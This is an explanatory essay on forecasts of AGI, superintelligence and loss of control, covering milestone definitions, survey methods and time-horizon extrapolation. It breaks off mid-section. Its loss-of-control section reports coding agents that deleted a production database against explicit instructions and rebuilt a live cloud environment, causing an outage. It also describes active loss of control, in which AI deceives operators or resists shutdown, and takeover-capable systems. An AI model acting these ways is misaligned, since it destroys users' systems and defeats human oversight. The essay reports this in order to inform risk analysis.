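# From AGI Forecasts to Loss-of-Control Dates, and What a Scaling Slowdown Would Change

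## AGI, superintelligence and loss of control: what each date refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all non-physical work. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters publish dates for its arrival that range from the next two or three years to the middle of the century. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

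AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. Loss of control is an event or a gradual change in the world, and a capable machine is not enough to cause it. A forecast of AGI is therefore not a forecast of loss of control, although the press often quotes it as one. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had rolled back his "timeline for AI doom", but the estimate he had moved was of when AI could write software on its own. TechCentral.ie described the same revision as a delay of superintelligence to 2034, which is at least a forecast of capability. By November 2026 headlines were reporting shorter timelines, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, cited experts who thought superintelligence might come as soon as the next year. Reading that as a date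 for catastrophe requires several further assumptions.

Forecasters make the same slip. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a history of its members' AGI forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The November 2020 entry is based on Kokotajlo's remark about a 50% chance of reaching "the point of no return" by 2030, and the November 2023 entry is based on an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The group plots both on one graph as dates for AGI.

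### The milestones, in order of difficulty

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, tests this by asking whether coding at the company would go as fast with no human coders and 5% of its computing power spent on running the AI as it would with human coders and no AI. The test does not cover what the project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The group's older forecasts used a harder milestone, the "superhuman coder", which had to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, according to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. The older dates for a superhuman coder are therefore not directly comparable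 with the newer dates for an AC.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a precise definition of AGI in its survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The system must be on sale and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists, so the date includes any time the experts take to be convinced.

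Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project's test gives the AI a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though only a tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

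Superintelligence needs a yardstick beyond the human range, and AI Futures Project builds one from the spread among humans. The gap between an ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. In symbols, with ability *s* in standard deviations:

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)]

If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, an ASI is twelve above it. No real population of professionals extends that far, so the project defines the scale over an imaginary, infinitely large population, which makes the definition exact but rather hard to check.

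A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that an AI writes and repairs all the code a leading AI company needs, within the 5% limit, but chooses experiments badly and cannot run a law firm's caseload. It is an AC but far from AGI. Now suppose that its developer improves it until it equals the top experts in 97% of American remote jobs, within the computing limit, but running it costs eight times a human's wage and the developer keeps it in-house. It passes the practical test for TED-AI but fails LEAP's test for AGI on three counts, because it is too expensive, it is not on sale, and a few occupations are still beyond its abilities. The milestones rise in order of skill, but conditions about price and sale can make the "harder" one arrive first. Those conditions matter for predicting when AI will change the labour market, but much less for loss of control, because a company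 can run a system internally even if it is too expensive to sell.

### What counts as losing control

The definition of loss of control given at the start follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The report covers outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and notes that experts disagree widely about whether such outcomes are likely. Its definition includes cases where regaining control is possible but very costly. The 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether those cases counted.

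Other definitions set the bar much lower. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a "Loss of Control Playbook" for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sort cases by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
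- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The playbook puts the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national-level disasters. It acknowledges that money is a crude proxy for persistence, but the measure does show that the literature focuses on severe outcomes. A review of 130 works found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for their economic damage to be estimated. Even the least damaging would cost around $30 billion, far above the threshold, and four end in extinction. The Safety Report's definition covers strict loss and the worst of the bounded cases. It also covers a world in which people survive but can never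 regain control, which the playbook leaves out of its scope as too uncertain.

The forecast date can move by decades depending on which degree of loss of control a forecaster means. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues argue that this has arguably already happened, because a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from December 2025, in which a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. People restored the service, so this looks like deviation. Bounded loss would require an AI with access to something like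 a power grid or a financial system, but it might not require abilities beyond the human range. Strict loss would require an AI to defeat every attempt to stop it, which most people would place well after AGI, if they expect it at all. The same forecaster could therefore answer "2025" for deviation, "the early 2030s" for bounded loss and "probably never" for strict loss.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In active loss, a system works against human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising control, which requires no capability that AI lacks today. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how competitive pressure and trust in AI lead people to hand over important decisions, until the decisions become too complex or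 opaque for anyone to oversee. Interviews by Bollinger and colleagues suggest that as agents prove useful in an office, operators check their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

Passive loss also has no obvious date. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that human control is not binary and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. Some of the literature reviewed in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes vulnerabilities that accumulate until a trigger point, which would at least provide a date in hindsight. An AGI forecast is of little use for predicting passive loss, because the pace depends on how fast institutions adopt AI and how carefully people monitor it. It is more useful for predicting severe active loss, which requires a very capable system. The Safety Report's chapter on loss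 of control covers only active loss.

### Medians, most likely years and conditional forecasts

A date such as "AGI in 2030" usually summarizes a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each year. Common summaries are the median, the time by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, and the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. The forecaster still sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027, the most likely year. Forecasts of AGI tend to be lopsided like this because it could arrive only a little earlier than expected but much later.

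The best-known confusion of the two arose over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company to superhuman AI within about three years, and many readers took 2027 for the authors' prediction. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

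When newer forecasts came out around the turn of the year, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians or model outputs, as AI Futures Project complained. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo figures that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, about two and a half years later than the old median of 2028, but the delay looks like about three and a half years if measured from the old mode of 2027. Both men have since revised their dates. The authors admit that they had not made the distinction between mode and median easy to find. As late as August 2026, Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one could debate whether "most likely" in the scenario meant the median or the mode.

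The way people write scenarios adds to the trouble. *AI 2027* builds its scenario period by period, and choosing the most likely next step each time gives an early finish. For example, if each of three consecutive steps has a two-thirds chance of taking one year and a one-third chance of taking three, the most likely length of each step is one year, which suggests three years in all. But the chance that all three steps take one year is only 8/27, or about 30%, and the most likely total is five years.

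A conditional forecast gives a date on the assumption that something else is true. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median year of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625), which happens in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two different questions, but the even-chance date is clearly several years after 2050. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes AGI look nearer than the experts' answers imply.

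The condition matters even more for loss of control. Someone who puts the chance of it ever happening at 20% has no overall median date for it, because their cumulative probability never reaches 50%. Any loss-of-control date they give therefore assumes that it happens, even if they don't say so. If their median on that assumption is 2040, they put the chance of loss of control by 2040 at 10%.

### From a milestone to a loss of control

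Many calculated dates are based on two measures, time horizon and effective compute. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A horizon of eight hours at 80% means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute quadruples.

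Extrapolating such measures gives a date for a milestone such as AC or AGI, which is the first step in a sequence of four. The second is the takeoff interval, the time between that milestone and superintelligence. The interval has to start from the same milestone as the forecast, because adding an interval measured from AC to a date for TED-AI counts the time between AC and TED-AI twice. The third step is meeting further conditions, of which Bengio and colleagues name three: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The fourth step, an active loss of control, occurs only when all of these conditions hold.

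The capability condition requires a takeover-capable system, meaning an AI that could cause a severe loss of control if it tried. This condition could be met before full superintelligence, because such a system might arrive partway through the takeoff interval. Safeguards might then contain it for years, or it might never try to take control.

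## How experts and forecasters are asked for dates

Many published dates for AGI come from asking people. A researcher picks a group, describes a milestone, collects guesses about when it will arrive, and merges them into a single curve. Each step involves choices, and some of them move the final date by decades.

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of such surveys, questioning AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 forecasts are now three years old, but the raw answers are public, so anyone can check how much of the result comes from the experts and how much from the method.

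### Who gets the invitation

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took place in October 2023. The project wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. The team sent a pre-announcement and many reminders, and paid respondents $50. About 15% of those invited took part, 2,778 researchers in all.

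That response rate is fairly normal for a mass mailing to specialists. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, from which the team expected only about 10% for a mailing of this size. Another large survey of AI researchers, with similar recruiting, had a response rate of 4%.

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently, and some probably would have. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, read the questions and declined to take part because he objected to their framing. Grace knows of a few such cases. In the 2024 round, she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this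 kind of research.

She replies that such refusals are probably rare, and that safety researchers, who are keener than most to take part, are too few to change the result much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Most of this defence concerns the survey's questions about catastrophe; for the dates, it is more useful to compare respondents with the people who never replied. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier than the rest. Correcting that imbalance would make the survey's date earlier, whereas most critics suspect the opposite.

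Better mailing cannot correct for the choice of whom to survey. People who publish at AI conferences have careers that depend on the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the over-representation of people optimistic about AI's potential as a known bias of expert surveys. These researchers also know a lot about training models, but the survey asked them about surgery and shop work too, which they may not know much about.

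### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defined human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Both definitions include physical work, which makes them harder to meet than AGI.

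Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but an even chance of full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later. At the 10% level the gap was smaller, 2027 against 2037. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, argued that the two results make no sense together.

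Some of the gap may come from how the questions were presented. AI Impacts asked about particular occupations before asking about all of them, so respondents had just been thinking about concrete jobs. It told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" only for the task question. A researcher who thinks that a war or a ban might halt AI could therefore ignore that risk when answering the task question but count it when answering the occupation question. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the instruction leaves unclear whether a deliberate slowdown would count as a negative disruption.

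Neither difference looks big enough to explain a 69-year gap. It seems more likely that people think of ordinary tasks when asked about "every task", but look for a job they think machines will never do when asked about "every occupation".

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the task date and one gave both the task and occupation dates.

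### Asking for years or for probabilities

An interviewer can elicit a probability distribution over dates by naming a probability and asking for a year, or by naming a year and asking for a probability. AI Impacts used both methods. It asked a random half of the respondents how many years would pass before the chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance of arrival within fixed numbers of years. Each person kept to one format throughout.

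Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts published, sets out the raw answers. The medians were:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

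In the task column, people asked for a year put a 50% chance at 2043, 20 years away. People asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and reached 50% only at 40 years, in 2063. The groups were large and randomly assigned, so their underlying opinions should have been much the same. The question format alone moved the 50% date by about 20 years.

Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts for single jobs. Respondents asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Adamczewski found the same pattern across the survey. A list of years may suggest to respondents what range of dates is reasonable, but the data do not show whether that causes the difference.

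Individual answers varied widely around the medians. With the highest and lowest 15% of answers excluded, estimates of the time until an even chance of machines doing every task ranged from 7 to 50 years. Estimates of the chance of this happening within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%.

AI Impacts doesn't dispute any of this. Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's serious weaknesses, and she keeps every version of the questions in each round so that the inconsistency stays visible. She argues that the survey is still worth running because governments already rely on some view of the future when they decide whether to regulate AI, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but a weaker defence of quoting a single year from it.

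### Fitting a curve to each answer

Each respondent gave three points, for example 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To merge the two formats, an analyst needs a curve for each respondent that gives a probability for every year. Comparing one survey with the next also requires these curves, because "within 20 years" ends in a different year for each survey.

AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Two numbers fix its shape. If *F*(*t*) is the curve's probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years, and the respondent attached probability *p*ᵢ to year *t*ᵢ, the team chose the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

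(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points, but usually not through three, so most respondents ended up with a curve that did not quite match what they had said. Using squared differences makes this worse, because a miss of a few percentage points counts the same near 100% as near 50%. When the three points did not fit, the procedure tended to match two of them and miss the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, but the fitted odds are about 7,000 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

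Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. He tried a different error measure, the log loss, which penalizes misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily, and he also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Both described individual respondents better but barely changed the combined curve, so the fitting method affects the date less than the other steps do. He says he does not fully understand why the combined curve changed so little, though part of the reason must be that most of the original fits were acceptable.

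### Combining the answers

Averaging the years does not usefully summarize several hundred forecasts, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean time to an even chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

AI Impacts averaged probabilities instead. For *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team fitted a gamma curve to each of the 1,714 answers to the task question, then took the mean of the curves for each year. Because no probability can exceed 100%, no single respondent can dominate the mean, but a confident minority can still shift it a lot. If three experts put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 22%, although two of the three think arrival very unlikely. The median is 5%. If the same three gave 30%, 95% and 99% for a much later year, the mean would be 75% and the median 95%.

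The mean therefore produces a flatter curve than the median, with more probability on very early and very late dates. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he plotted. He chose the median mostly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities or the years. He has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He could not average the odds, because so many respondents were at or near 0% or 100% that the result would also have been 0% or 100%.

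His larger change was to treat the task question and the occupation question as two wordings of one question, and to pool the answers with equal weight. The results compare like this:

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

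(Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the even-chance year for occupations, where the published survey has 2116.)

Pooling the questions moved the even-chance date from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his own curves and medians to each question separately, the even-chance years were very close to the original ones. The choice between mean and median has a large effect, but mainly at the ends of the curves. The 80% date for occupations is as late as 2843 because a minority think full automation is centuries away or will never happen, and their low probabilities hold down the average.

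The pooled date of 2073 stops people from picking whichever number suits them, but it isn't an answer to either question AI Impacts asked. If both wordings describe nearly the same event, at least one set of answers is wrong by decades, and pooling them doesn't reveal which. Adamczewski claims only moderate confidence in the pooling, but he is much surer that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. On the occupation question, answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a middling probability represents almost nobody's view. He advises dropping the single year and saying that the experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

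Comparing survey rounds avoids some of these problems, since the questions have stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six between those rounds. The forecasts moved earlier again in the 2024 survey, which had fewer respondents. AI Impacts' report on that survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". Even the 2024 answers predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

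### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute picks the experts for its LEAP panel, whereas AI Impacts writes to everyone on a list of authors. The institute's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of political and economic events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, describes monthly surveys. Picking the experts makes it harder for outsiders to judge who is missing, but the institute can put the same question to the same people months later, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in who replied.

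The experts' AGI forecast quoted earlier comes from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it happens. On that condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

Without the condition, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. In the pooled AI Impacts data from 2023, the chance reached 20% in 2048. Some of that nine-year difference may reflect developments in AI since then, but LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so its date should be earlier anyway.

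Asking when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists gives the question an eventual clear answer, which "when will AGI exist?" may never have. The forecast is therefore partly about the panel. An expert could be certain that AGI will exist by 2040 and still expect half of their colleagues to disagree until 2045 because the best humans are still better in some occupation. The missing 20% likewise mixes two beliefs, that AGI will not arrive this century and that it will arrive without convincing a majority. The Forecasting Research Institute's report also defines the milestone in two ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile definition with the limit on cost, but a footnote defines it as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and includes no cost limit. If panelists had the footnote's version in mind, their dates refer to something closer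 to TED-AI.

This kind of wording can easily mislead even the organisation that wrote it, as happened with an earlier LEAP result. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A reader checked the report and pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute corrected the claim.

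The share of the panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. An expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but that about 23% of the panel will call it rapid. That expert would answer 23%, despite giving rapid progress a probability close to zero. Another expert would also answer 23% if they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid and otherwise expected nobody to. An average of 23% is consistent with either view. The AGI question is safer because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority verdict by the panel, but "experts give an 80% chance of AGI this century" still omits the panel's role.

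### How the answers differ between groups

Superforecasters now give earlier dates than the experts, which is a little surprising given their reputation for caution about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours on software tasks, at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups predicted a time horizon of between 3 and 4 hours for the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

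These answers also show that the panel treats coding ability as little evidence that AGI is near. The experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks around 2030 and a majority to recognise AGI around 2050, if it comes. They must expect most of the two decades between those dates to be spent on everything else AGI requires: other occupations, reliability, cost, and persuading the panel.

Superforecasters have also changed their minds the most. The institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters had reason to raise their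 ratings, since they had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Individuals' answers have still converged only partly. About three quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% went down by more than a level.

Where people work affects their forecasts more than whether they are called experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure that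 gap reliably. A survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared opinion inside one such company with opinion outside it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

Staff at such a company see models before anyone else does, which is a reason to listen to them. But many presumably chose to work there because they already expected fast progress, and a survey of opinions cannot separate the effect of early access from that of self-selection. Some of the differences between groups are also not disagreements. Sacher and colleagues asked people about their own jobs, and more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers think so about theirs.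 Both groups could be right, because a software company employs many programmers, while the American workforce includes many nurses, drivers and cooks.

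## How dates are calculated from trends in AI performance

Forecasters can also calculate a date from a quantity that has grown steadily, an estimate of its growth rate, and the level it must reach for the milestone to count as met. They can measure the quantity and its growth rate, but someone has to choose the level. These forecasts therefore depend partly on opinion too, but readers can see the chosen level and try a different one.

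### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the rest of the procedure. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

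The curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and each doubling halves its odds. Its odds are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

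The comparison also makes the AI look somewhat more capable than it is. The professionals start each task with no background, like a new hire, so an employee who already knew the code would need less time. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them, but agents do worse on messier work.

### Extending the line

If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

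*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

and the time needed to reach a target *H** is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H** / *H*₀)

AI models' time horizon doubled about every seven months (196 days) from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) got the same figure when it remeasured the newer models on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Growth has since been much faster. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

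If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That is 22 months at the recent rate (autumn 2028) and 43 months at the older rate (mid-2030).

Whether the recent rate will last is disputed. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found growth of about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the speed to reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, and predicted that the boost would fade once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check. METR's November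 tests included some work of that kind, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

The horizon of any particular model is quite uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long. However, the date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.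 At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. In that case the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

A larger discrepancy appears when AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' general test scores, with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. That gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, horizons on real work double more slowly than METR's, and the delay is longer for more distant targets.

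### The target, and the shape of the curve

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from a three-year horizon at 80% success to a one-year horizon at the same success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so this change moves the AC date just over six months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC.

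Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be easier than the one before. One argument that doublings must eventually get easier is that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, and a quantity that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite. But we can't tell from this argument when the acceleration would start, and the early data showed no sign of it. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

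The time-horizon scale is uneven, which makes the shape of the trend harder to judge. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons took place within this easy range.

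A small change in the assumption has a large effect. The table shows the number of months to each target, starting from 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | One working year | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 17 | 23 |
| The same time | 22 | 34 |
| 10% more time than the last | 29 | 53 |

In the top row, all the doublings together take at most 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029 and the choice of target hardly matters. It matters a great deal in the bottom row. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reports that the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

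### Extrapolating uplift instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project switched its main method to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the project extrapolates uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. The simple version has three inputs: the uplift now (*u*₀), the doubling time of uplift minus one (*d*), and the uplift at which an AI would count as an AC (*u**). The time to AC is

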